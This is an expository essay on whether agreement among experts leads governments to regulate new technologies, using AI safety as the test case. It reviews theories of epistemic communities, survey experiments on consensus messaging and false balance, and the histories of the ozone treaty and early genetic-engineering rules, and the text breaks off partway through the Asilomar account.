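# Expert consensus and political action on transformative technology, with AI safety as the test case

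## What the claim says and what counts as consensus

Expert consensus is general agreement among the specialists on a question. A common view holds that agreement among specialists on what to recommend leads governments to act on powerful new technologies, and that a split into rival camps leads them to do nothing. Proponents of this view often cite the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The AI safety debate concerns catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and what governments should require of the companies that build such systems. It is a harder case because direct evidence is scarce, since no such catastrophe has happened, and because eminent researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the danger, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, rejects the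 warning.

### Two strengths of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that consensus makes action more likely. The strong form is that consensus is necessary, so a government facing divided experts will not act. Action here means adopting a binding measure, and inaction means leaving the rules as they are when someone has proposed one. Voluntary pledges are a separate category, because a company can drop a pledge without breaking any law.

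The two forms need different evidence. A single binding measure that passed while the relevant experts openly disagreed would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Testing the weak form requires comparing how often governments act with and without consensus in otherwise similar cases, which are hard to find. Consensus is not sufficient under either form, because a government can ignore experts who all agree. The strong form already looks doubtful. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI researchers should work much harder to reach agreement, but concedes that governments have set important policy without consulting scientists at all.

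Both forms depend on a chain of four steps: experts form judgements, they speak jointly or against one another, the public and officials perceive agreement or division, and officials act or wait. The chain can break at any point. Experts who privately agree may never say so together. Perceived consensus, the amount of agreement a person believes there is among experts, may differ from the real amount. Officials who perceive the level of agreement correctly may still have other reasons to act or wait.

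A policy decision can also come before the expert advice that supports it. In *Introduction*, written for a collection he edited on experts and international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) notes that officials sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they already want, and can later point to the experts to spread the blame. Expert agreement and political action may also share a cause. Haas draws on G. John Ikenberry's study, in the same collection, of the economists who planned the Anglo-American postwar settlement, which suggested that specialists could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. If calm politics makes it easier both for experts to agree and for governments to act, agreement and action will appear together even where neither causes the other.

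Haas is more cautious than the popular version of the claim about what happens when experts divide. He writes that where the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, issues have tended to be resolved less on their technical merits than on their political ones. A political resolution might be a ban, a subsidy or no action. On this account, division weakens experts' influence over the decision, but showing that it usually leads to inaction requires a further argument.

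### Four things experts can agree about

The claim that AI experts disagree means little until someone states what they disagree about, which may be a fact, the size of a risk, a priority or a policy.

One question of fact is whether the computation used to train an AI model can be measured reliably. Bommasani takes it that it can. A question about the size of a risk is how much danger a developer creates by releasing a model openly for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which 96 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership, found broad agreement that open release should be judged by its "marginal" risk, roughly the danger that openness adds to what exists without it. The same experts disagree on how large that addition currently is. Researchers also differ on priorities, such as how much attention near-term harms deserve compared with longer-term ones. On policy,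 an executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and researchers disagree on whether the law should use such thresholds at all. Some favour them if governments design them well, some reject them because computation is a poor proxy for danger, and some would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself.

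Agreement on a fact does not guarantee agreement on a policy. Everyone may accept that computation can be measured and still disagree about setting a threshold for it, because a threshold makes sense only if computation tracks danger. People can also support the same policy for different reasons, which is called an incompletely theorised agreement. As Bommasani points out, researchers who rank near-term and longer-term risks differently can both support better tools for measuring what AI systems do. They can therefore make a joint recommendation despite disagreeing about priorities.

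Expertise also counts for less as the question moves from fact to policy. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column by a risk-communication consultant, argues that technical experts have no special credibility on values and policy. A chemist may know how fast a compound breaks down, but how much an industry should pay to stop using it depends partly on what people care about. The column also describes how experts' values influence their judgments of fact. In the 2017 fight over American health insurance, experts who worried most about poor people losing cover thought the promised savings were exaggerated, while experts who valued the savings expected fewer people to lose cover. Yet the bill could in principle have both saved a lot of money and left many people without cover. This is one consultant's observation from four decades of practice, without data on how often it happens, but it gives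 a reason to be wary when a group's factual estimates all favour the policy it prefers.

### How much agreement makes a consensus

Unanimity is too strict a test of consensus. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker requires complete agreement within the expert community. Miller disagrees in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, pointing out that a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet universities teach the causal link as fact and doctors rely on it to treat patients. For Miller, a consensus exists when the majority view has this kind of institutional support and dissent is marginal. Even by this looser test, there is no consensus on catastrophic AI risk, because some of the field's most decorated members dissent, whichever view one calls the majority.

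Researchers have tried to measure agreement by analysing published papers. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, sorted the abstracts of papers on global climate change by the position they took and found none that were sceptical. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used an algorithm to look for clusters in citation networks, assuming that a citation more often signals agreement than disagreement. Critics replied that separating approving citations from hostile ones produces different clusters, according to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Both methods need a large body of research on a well-defined question, so they suit climate science better than forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet.

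A consensus also differs from a sum of private opinions. Miller treats it as joint acceptance, in which members let a proposition stand as the group's position and defend it when they speak for the group, whatever each privately believes. A poll of AI researchers is therefore different from a statement that the same researchers sign, even when the same percentage endorses the claim in both.

Bommasani distinguishes forming consensus from generating and synthesising evidence. Experiments, model tests and company reports generate evidence. Synthesis means gathering and weighing existing evidence, and it can end with a description of a disagreement. In consensus formation, experts reach agreement where they can, through deliberation or some other procedure. He considers the *International AI Safety Report* mainly synthesis. Writing before the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI,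 he found no established process of consensus formation for AI policy anywhere, and proposed that the field's largest conference take on the job.

The best-known theory of how expert agreement reaches governments is Haas's account of epistemic communities. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share:

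- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which measures would help;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a common policy aim.

Such groups gain influence when officials are uncertain, often after a shock. The experts explain what is causing the problem and what each course of action would probably do, and officials may then revise their idea of the national interest. If members of the network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis. Causal beliefs separate such a community from a lobby. Haas expects its members to withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermine those beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Shared values and a shared policy aim separate it from a profession. Economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians might form an epistemic community.

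That last example shows that an epistemic community is not the same thing as a consensus of the field. Keynesians can share all four items while other economists oppose them, and by the same reasoning two opposed camps of AI researchers could each qualify. Members of a community also don't have to agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control as several factions with common ground against shared rivals. His case suggests that agreement on a limited programme can be enough. It is uncertain how far such cases generalise. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on the concept has been limited to groups of scientists and single cases. A single case in which united experts got the policy they wanted cannot show what would have happened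 if they had disagreed.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Officials and voters rely on expert agreement because they cannot check the arguments. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a layperson cannot establish whether it is true. He says such statements make up much of any expert's argument, and a layperson is no better placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Laypeople are left with indirect evidence: which expert answers the other's objections, what credentials each has, who pays them, how often they have been right before, and how many other experts take each side. Goldman thinks past record may be the best of these. Most people cannot assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but anyone can check it on the day. Predictions of catastrophe from AI cannot yet be checked this way, so laypeople have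 to rely more on how many experts take each side.

Whether the count deserves that weight depends on how the experts came by their opinions. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose expert X would believe a hypothesis H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if it were false. Learning that X believes H multiplies the odds on H by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a listener who began at even odds should now put H at 80%. If a second expert, Y, believes H too, the odds change by a further factor:

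P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, this factor is again 4, and the probability of H rises to about 94%. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and H stays at 80%, even with a hundred such disciples. Someone who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if the figure is 40% whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y has some chance of catching X's mistakes, either by running separate experiments or by testing X's reasons before accepting them.

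It is debatable how often real experts meet this condition. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson may presume independence unless there is reason to doubt it. Goldman answered that the presumption is unsafe because people in the same field very commonly take ideas from the same third party. *When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, disputes his general principle about non-independent opinions and argues that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic above is correct, but it applies only to followers who are equally likely to agree with their leader whether the leader is right or wrong. A person who chose the leader with care may not be such a follower, because the choice itself carries some information. Where nearly all experts are on one side, a layperson can usually still go with them. When the split is closer, counting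 experts helps little, since a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one.

Shared interests cause a similar problem. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If a whole field shares an interest, asking more of its members will not reveal it. Miller therefore argues that a layperson should infer truth from consensus only if the experts use the same standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree are socially diverse. He illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Even if population studies, animal experiments and laboratory work all supported it,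 one should doubt it if tobacco companies had paid for all the research. Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, thinks that stricter methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose as diversity. Miller's test is more practical for an official who cannot assess methods, because affiliations and funding are easier to look up.

Experts may also present a consensus that they do not have. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, which leading geneticists had drafted as a consensus statement. It concealed major disagreements among them about safe doses, which an official reading it could not have detected. According to John Beatty, on whose work Miller relies, the geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.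 Because officials respond to the agreement they perceive, a government that acted on such a report would fit the claim about consensus and action as well as one that acted on agreement backed by good evidence. Haas likewise accepts that his theory of epistemic communities concerns their political influence and does not require the knowledge on which they agree to be true.

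## What experiments show about messages of expert agreement and disagreement

Experiments can test part of the chain from expert judgement to government action. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group that experts agree or disagree, then compare its answers with those of a group that was told nothing. Most of these experiments concern climate change, because the public greatly underestimates how much climate scientists agree. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) report that at least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. They cite a survey in which only 12% of Americans estimated the share at 90% or higher.

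### From perceived agreement to support for action

The same researchers proposed the gateway belief model, a theory of how information about scientific agreement changes political attitudes. In the model, the information first changes how much agreement people think there is among scientists. That perception then affects whether they believe climate change is happening, whether they think humans cause it, and how much they worry about it. The two beliefs also affect worry, and all three affect support for action. The effects should shrink at each step, because a person who hears that 97% of climate scientists agree learns a lot about what scientists think, less about the climate, and nothing about which policies would help.

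In the 2015 experiment, 1,104 Americans answered questions about climate change on scales from 0 to 100 at the start and end of a survey. In between, the treatment group saw the 97% figure in one of several formats, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. Across the whole sample, including the control group, the average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%. Belief that climate change is happening rose by 3.9 points, belief that humans cause it by 4.0, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7. These changes do not isolate the message's effect. Relative to the control group, the message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points.

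The published coefficients allow a rough calculation of how much of that effect reached support for action. On the route through worry, each extra point of perceived consensus goes with 0.07 of a point more worry, and each point of worry with 0.19 of a point more support. Multiplying the two gives 0.013. The model has four other routes, and adding them brings the total to about 0.04. A message that raises perceived consensus by 12.8 points should therefore raise support by

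12.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.5

or half a point on a 100-point scale. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people's values affect their view of scientific evidence, questioned whether an effect on support for action had any practical importance.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, who originated the model, then ran a much larger replication, reported in *The Gateway Belief Model* (2019). They randomly divided 6,301 Americans into two almost equal groups. They hid the study's purpose by adding questions about the Apple Watch and drunk-driving rules, and told participants, falsely, that they would see a random statement from a large database of media claims. Everyone in the treatment group read the same sentence about the 97%, while the control group sorted words.

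| Measure | Change with the message | Change in the control group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100%) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.88 means that the average person who read the message moved further than about 81% of the control group. A d of 0.09 lowers that figure to about 54%, and 50% would mean no effect. Worry rose in both groups, so most of the increase among people who read the message probably came from answering the same questions twice or from some other feature of the survey. The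 message added 0.10 of a point to worry and 0.08 of a point to support for action. These effects are small, but the sample was large enough to distinguish them from chance, and they come from comparing the two groups directly, so they do not depend on the model being right.

Other researchers have also found that messages about expert consensus change perceived consensus more than belief. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message had an average effect of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief in the scientific facts, measured in g, which can be read in much the same way as d. The results for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar, but there were too few vaccination experiments to support a conclusion.

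That analysis covered only effects on belief. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) tests the whole model, using nine studies with 12,975 participants, and reports that a consensus message also affects support for action, the model's last step. The 2019 replication appears to be one of the nine studies. If the analysis used its full sample, nearly half of the participants came from that one experiment, which was run by the researchers who proposed the model. That would make the evidence on support for action less independent than the number of studies suggests.

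### Whether perceived consensus causes the later changes

Random assignment lets researchers identify the message's effects, but not how the message produced them. Suppose some people take the survey more seriously than others. They may remember the 97% figure better, and they may also worry more simply because they have spent a few minutes thinking about the climate. Perceived consensus and worry would then rise in the same people even if neither affected the other, and path analysis, the statistical method behind the model, would show a link between them. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change perceived consensus while holding everything else fixed, and no message can guarantee that.

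Van der Linden and colleagues reply that they analysed changes in each person's answers under random assignment, which supports stronger causal conclusions than a one-time survey. Subtracting each person's earlier answers from their later ones removes stable differences between people, such as how much they generally worry about the environment. It does not remove differences in how strongly people react to being in the experiment, which is the difficulty in the example above.

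The replication also departed from the model by finding a direct link from perceived consensus to support. In 2015, the two beliefs and worry accounted for the whole statistical effect of perceived consensus on support. In 2019, the effect by way of these three was 0.04, and the direct link was slightly larger, at 0.06. The researchers take this as a sign that perceived consensus matters even more than they had thought. It could also mean that the model omits something, such as trust in scientists, which might rise along with both perceived consensus and support.

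Some messages change perceived consensus without changing belief, which is harder for the theory to explain. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) reports an experiment with 696 psychology students in New Zealand. Students who read that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimate of the agreement from 79% to 92%. Their average belief in human-caused climate change was 5.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44 in the control group, a difference easily explained by chance. The path analysis still showed a significant indirect effect, because students whose estimates rose more also tended to believe more.

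The gateway model's defenders say that an indirect effect without a total effect is common in psychology and theoretically legitimate, and that small studies can miss small effects. The second argument applies to Kerr and Wilson's study, which had 142 students in one group and 122 in the other. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, the size that the 2019 replication found for belief that global warming is happening, requires about 800 people in each group. The students also already accepted climate change more than most people do, which left little room for an increase. But the total effect is what matters for politics. If a message leaves people's beliefs unchanged on average, it gives an official no more public support to work with, even if perceived consensus pushed those beliefs upwards.

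In the same experiment, the result was clearer for genetically modified food. A statement that 97% of food scientists consider it safe raised the students' estimate of agreement from 57% to 87%. Belief in its safety was 4.37 among those who read the statement, against 4.02 in the control group. The students knew less about expert opinion on this subject, so they learned more from the message. This suggests that announcing a consensus changes minds most when people have not yet heard about it. However, Kerr and Wilson chose the 97% figure for food scientists to match the climate message, and they doubt that it reflects the real level of agreement.

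### Partisanship and competing messages

Kahan and his colleagues expected consensus messages to divide people further. Under their theory of cultural cognition, people accept or reject expert claims depending on whether the claims fit the outlook of their social group. An American conservative who hears that climate scientists agree might conclude that the scientists are biased, while a liberal would feel that their view was confirmed.

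In both gateway experiments, by contrast, Republicans raised their estimate of scientific agreement more than Democrats did. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that starting points explain part of the difference. In 2019 liberals began with an average estimate of 76% and conservatives with 62%, so liberals could rise by only 21 points before reaching 97%, while conservatives could rise by 35. The researchers' other explanation is that changing one's mind about what scientists think is less threatening than changing one's politics, especially for people who see scientists as neutral.

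The message moved conservatives more than liberals mainly in their estimates of what scientists think. The experiment showed no reliable difference between the two groups in how much the message changed their own belief in global warming, their worry or their support for action. There was a statistically significant indirect effect through perceived consensus, but it was tiny.

Kahan also disputes that ignorance of the consensus is the problem. According to survey evidence from the Cultural Cognition Project, with which he is associated, overwhelming majorities of both Republicans and Democrats already think that climate scientists believe carbon dioxide emissions warm the atmosphere. A person can know this and still put the share of scientists who agree at 62%. Kahan and van der Linden's group disagree about why people give such a low figure. Correcting it may help if people are mistaken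 about the facts, but if they give it because they distrust the scientists or dislike the policies associated with them, a higher figure on the second questionnaire may not change much else.

Consensus messages may also make people resent being told what to think, a reaction psychologists call reactance. One research team had found that a consensus message could lower support for climate policy indirectly by provoking this resentment, but did not report whether support fell overall. Rode (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to estimate the overall effect. Consensus messages had a small positive effect on climate attitudes (g = 0.09), and political affiliation did not significantly change it. Any resentment in these experiments was too weak to reverse the average effect.

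Outside an experiment, people hear many messages, some of them contradictory. Kahan therefore questions whether laboratory results hold when politicians and commentators compete to interpret the same facts. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a controlled experiment may overstate a message's real-world effect, but argue that a campaign could repeat the message many times through trusted speakers, whereas their participants saw it once.

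In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) tested how long such gains last by surveying the same people in four waves. Reading accurate science coverage immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and raised their support for government action on climate change, but these gains had largely disappeared by the later waves. A campaign would probably have to keep repeating its message to keep its gains, even as opponents published their own material.

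The effect also depends on the country. In Germany, where more people already accept human-caused climate change, researchers have found that consensus messages change what people think about scientists but have little influence on their other climate attitudes.

### What disagreement does

The claim about expert camps needs evidence that hearing about disagreement reduces support for action. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, told 1,000 Americans about different levels of agreement among scientists on an environmental problem. Even a small dissenting minority reduced support, which was lower when participants heard that 80% of scientists agreed than when they heard that 98% did. Support was highest among people who had heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that people assume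 a very high level of consensus by default, so a stronger consensus will not win more support unless there is almost no dissent.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gateway experiments, in which Americans estimated agreement at about 67% before reading any message. If people already had that figure in mind, hearing "80%" should have raised their support. One possible explanation is that most people have no figure in mind until a survey asks for one. Hearing that 80% of scientists agree would then introduce the idea that a fifth do not, and people would notice that more than the size of the majority. If so, publicising a moderately strong consensus would be risky, because some listeners would learn of the dissent for the first time.

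Kerr and Wilson obtained a different result when they told some students that only 63% of climate scientists agree. The students' estimates of agreement fell from 79% to 67%, about as much as the 97% message had raised them, but their belief in human-caused climate change stayed the same. Presumably they had formed that belief over years of school lessons and news coverage, and one sentence about a survey was not enough to change it. The effect of such a message on perceived consensus also depends on what the audience expected. The same figure for food scientists did not lower students' estimates, because that group had already guessed 64%.

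Journalists often convey disagreement by quoting one expert on each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all experts agree. A common remedy is to also state what most experts think. The BBC and other news organisations have adopted this approach, but the psychologist Derek Koehler points out in *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* that there had been little research on whether it works.

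Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, asked participants to judge how far the experts on a panel agreed. Every participant saw a table showing exactly how many panel members took a positive, neutral or negative view, which was all the information the task required. Some participants also read two short comments, one from each side, and Koehler told them how he had selected these. Some panels consisted of film critics, and the others of economists answering questions about economic issues. For films that critics generally praised, participants who read comments saw one very favourable remark and one very unfavourable one, although the table showed that favourable reviews far outnumbered the others.

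People who read the opposing comments perceived less agreement overall and were worse at telling issues with strong consensus from issues without it. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even where agreement was high. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that in the economics experiment, which included a question about a carbon tax, people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

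Koehler suggests several reasons why people do not simply rely on the table. One is that people find it hard to discount an example even when they know it was chosen for being unusual. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a prison guard they knew to be exceptionally cruel still drew conclusions about prison guards in general. Two opposing comments may also lead readers to think expert opinion is evenly split, or make them feel generally uncertain. Koehler's experiments showed that the distortion occurs, but not which of these explanations is correct.

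This result bears directly on the claim about consensus and action, because participants judged whether the experts agreed enough to guide policy. A reader who hears from two experts may decide that the government should wait, even when the count of expert opinion is heavily on one side. But the experiments did not measure whether participants themselves still supported the policy.

Imundo (2021) found a similar distortion in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered perceived consensus even when participants also read the consensus view, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Northwestern University (2022), where her co-author works, reported that false balance sometimes made readers wonder whether an issue was worth taking seriously. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, falsely balanced news articles also lowered perceived consensus, but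 the effect was barely statistically significant. The articles had no statistically significant effect on acceptance of climate change, trust in scientists or support for policy.

Applying these findings to AI requires some care. Quoting one expert from each camp may fairly represent expert opinion on catastrophic risk from AI. It would be false balance on narrower questions where researchers mostly agree, such as whether to judge open releases by their marginal risk. A newspaper that frames every AI question as a dispute between the same two camps could make these areas of agreement hard to see.

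Misinformation about the amount of agreement can also lower support for action. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two experiments that used the website of the Oregon petition, a discredited document claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists deny human-caused climate change. In the larger experiment, with 755 participants, those who saw the website put scientific agreement at 63%, compared with 72% in the control group. Their support for action was 5.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44. They were also slightly less convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and slightly less worried about it.

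That difference of 0.20 in support is more than twice the 0.08 that the true 97% message added in the 2019 replication, which used the same scale and nearly the same question. The comparison is rough, because the samples differed and the petition made claims about the climate as well as about scientists. But it suggests that a false message of disagreement can change support at least as much as a true message of agreement.

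However, the effect did not spread as the gateway model predicts. People whose estimate of scientific agreement fell more did not reliably lose more belief or worry, although their support for action did fall more. In the smaller experiment, all 207 participants read the 97% message, and half of them saw the petition a week later. The petition lowered perceived consensus and belief that climate change is happening, but its effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from chance. Logemann and colleagues suggest that their mostly liberal participants had firm views on the climate, or that losing confidence in a consensus works differently from gaining it. They had not registered the analysis in advance, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

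### Officials, and the gap between a survey answer and a law

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, mostly people who had signed up to take online surveys. The political scientist Nathan Lee studied American state and local policymakers instead. In a survey experiment, he gave them established expert findings on needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control, subjects he chose because some findings would be unwelcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. The policymakers' views moved towards the evidence regardless of which party it suited. This gives some support to the idea that officials listen when experts agree, but because Lee used established findings, his experiment does not show how officials respond to divided advice. A direct test of the claim about expert camps would need to give some officials united advice and others divided advice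 on the same proposal, then compare their willingness to adopt it.

Officials may respond to disagreement differently from the public. They can ask the experts why they disagree, and their staff can read the research. They also have more to lose from a mistake, and some have reasons to prefer delay whatever the experts think. Results from online panels are therefore a weak guide to how a minister or legislator would react.

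The surveys also measure attitudes that are more general than support for a law. The 2019 replication measured "support for action" by asking whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change. The question does not mention government, a tax, a ban or a price. Someone can want people to do more and still vote against a higher fuel duty, so an experiment that increases "support for action" has not shown an increase in support for a binding measure.

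Another mismatch is that almost all of this research concerns agreement on a fact, such as the human cause of climate change or the safety of a food, while the claim that governments act when specialists agree concerns agreement on what to recommend. Agreement on a recommendation might influence people more than agreement on a fact, since they do not have to work out what follows from it. It might also influence them less, if they trust experts on facts but not on policy. Koehler's economics questions come closest to addressing this, but they tested perceptions of agreement rather than willingness to follow it.

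No published experiment appears to have told people how far AI researchers agree about catastrophic risk and then measured support for regulating AI. Climate experimenters can truthfully report that 97% of specialists agree, but there is no comparable figure for catastrophic risk from AI. An honest message would have to describe the division among researchers, or their agreement on something narrower. Many people also have less settled views on AI than on the climate, so a message might change their views more, as the statement about genetically modified food did in New Zealand. The next message might also change them back more easily.

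Even a large and lasting change in opinion would affect the law only if a lack of public support had been holding the government back. In the 2015 experiment, average support for action on climate change was already 75 out of 100 before participants read about the consensus. In 2019 it started at 5.46 out of 7, where 4 meant that people were already doing the right amount. On average, these Americans already wanted more done, so if their government was slow to act, the reason was probably something that a message about scientific agreement could not change.

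## Ozone, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons

Survey experiments cannot test the last step of the chain, when officials decide whether to act, so that evidence has to come from history. Four episodes are useful because the experts left a record of what they agreed on and the date of the government's decision is known: the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, the first rules for genetic engineering, the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, and the negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests.

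### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are long-lived gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

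In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives much of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. He argues that they influenced the timing and strictness of the rules. But a diagram based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, alongside Molina, Rowland and other scientists. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. It is less surprising that the expert community got the policy it wanted if its members included the people who made that policy.

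The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains the American position by its costs and benefits. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), he argues that the United States would join a climate treaty only if the perceived benefits improved greatly relative to the perceived costs, as they had for ozone. According to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), he later claimed that President Reagan disregarded conservative ridicule of the scientists because the cancers avoided would alone justify the policy. Grundmann's *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) disputes Sunstein's account.

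Phasing out CFCs cost less because some substitutes were already available and others were expected soon. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) treats companies as central because the problem had a mainly technological solution.

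The two explanations overlap. Estimating how many skin cancers a ban would avoid required accepting expert findings that CFCs destroy ozone and that the extra radiation causes skin cancer. The estimated cost of a ban depended much less on those findings, because a good substitute makes a ban cheaper however many atmospheric scientists support it.

The timing also limits how much of the treaty's adoption scientific agreement can explain. When governments signed it, most specialists accepted that continued growth in CFC use would deplete ozone, but this prediction came from computer models. They still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic hole, which some attributed to chlorine and others to changes in air circulation. The strongest statement of agreement came on 15 March 1988 from the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA. It reported that ozone had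 already declined over populated northern latitudes and that chlorine from human activity was probably the main cause of the Antarctic loss. The US Senate had already approved the treaty unanimously, on 14 March according to a statement by Reagan that Sunstein quotes.

Later events fit the claim better. Within two weeks of the panel's report, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. Firmer agreement among scientists may have helped make the rules stricter. But progress on substitutes in the same years would have had a similar effect, and the sequence of events alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

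### The contrast with climate policy

In Sunstein's comparison, which Orszag and Dinan (2008) summarise in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the United States supported ozone controls early and strongly but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant about ozone controls but active on greenhouse gases. Officials in both countries could read the same journals and consult the same scientists, so scientific agreement cannot explain why the two governments differed. They may have differed because each country expected different costs and benefits.

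In 1997, the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrial countries' emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, had already concluded that the evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. President George W. Bush nevertheless opposed the treaty, saying it would seriously harm the American economy. In the same statement, which Sunstein quotes beside Reagan's, Bush also cited a "clear consensus" against Kyoto, referring to a 95–0 vote in the Senate.

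Climate change differs from ozone depletion in more than the level of expert agreement, so the comparison is imperfect. The environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) points out that a much broader set of activities causes climate change, and that dealing with it requires a far larger range of measures. Legal Planet adds that the likely victims are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop. These differences could explain slow action on climate change even if experts had agreed equally firmly about both problems.

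A defender of the claim could also say that climate scientists agreed on the cause of climate change but not on a policy. That defence works better for the 1990s than for later years. In 2012 Sunstein wrote that economists of diverse views thought a sensible international agreement would have benefits far greater than its costs. But the word "sensible" left open how much each country should cut and who should pay, the questions that divided governments.

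### The first rules for genetic engineering

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply, and some feared that the altered bacteria would escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the response remarkably swift, because the techniques had attracted wide attention only the year before.

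The committee also asked for an international meeting, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. They did not agree on how dangerous the work was. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledge that assessments of the risks might differ, and expect early estimates to be "difficult and intuitive". The participants did agree on a procedure, which was to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk, starting with stricter standards and changing them as knowledge improved.

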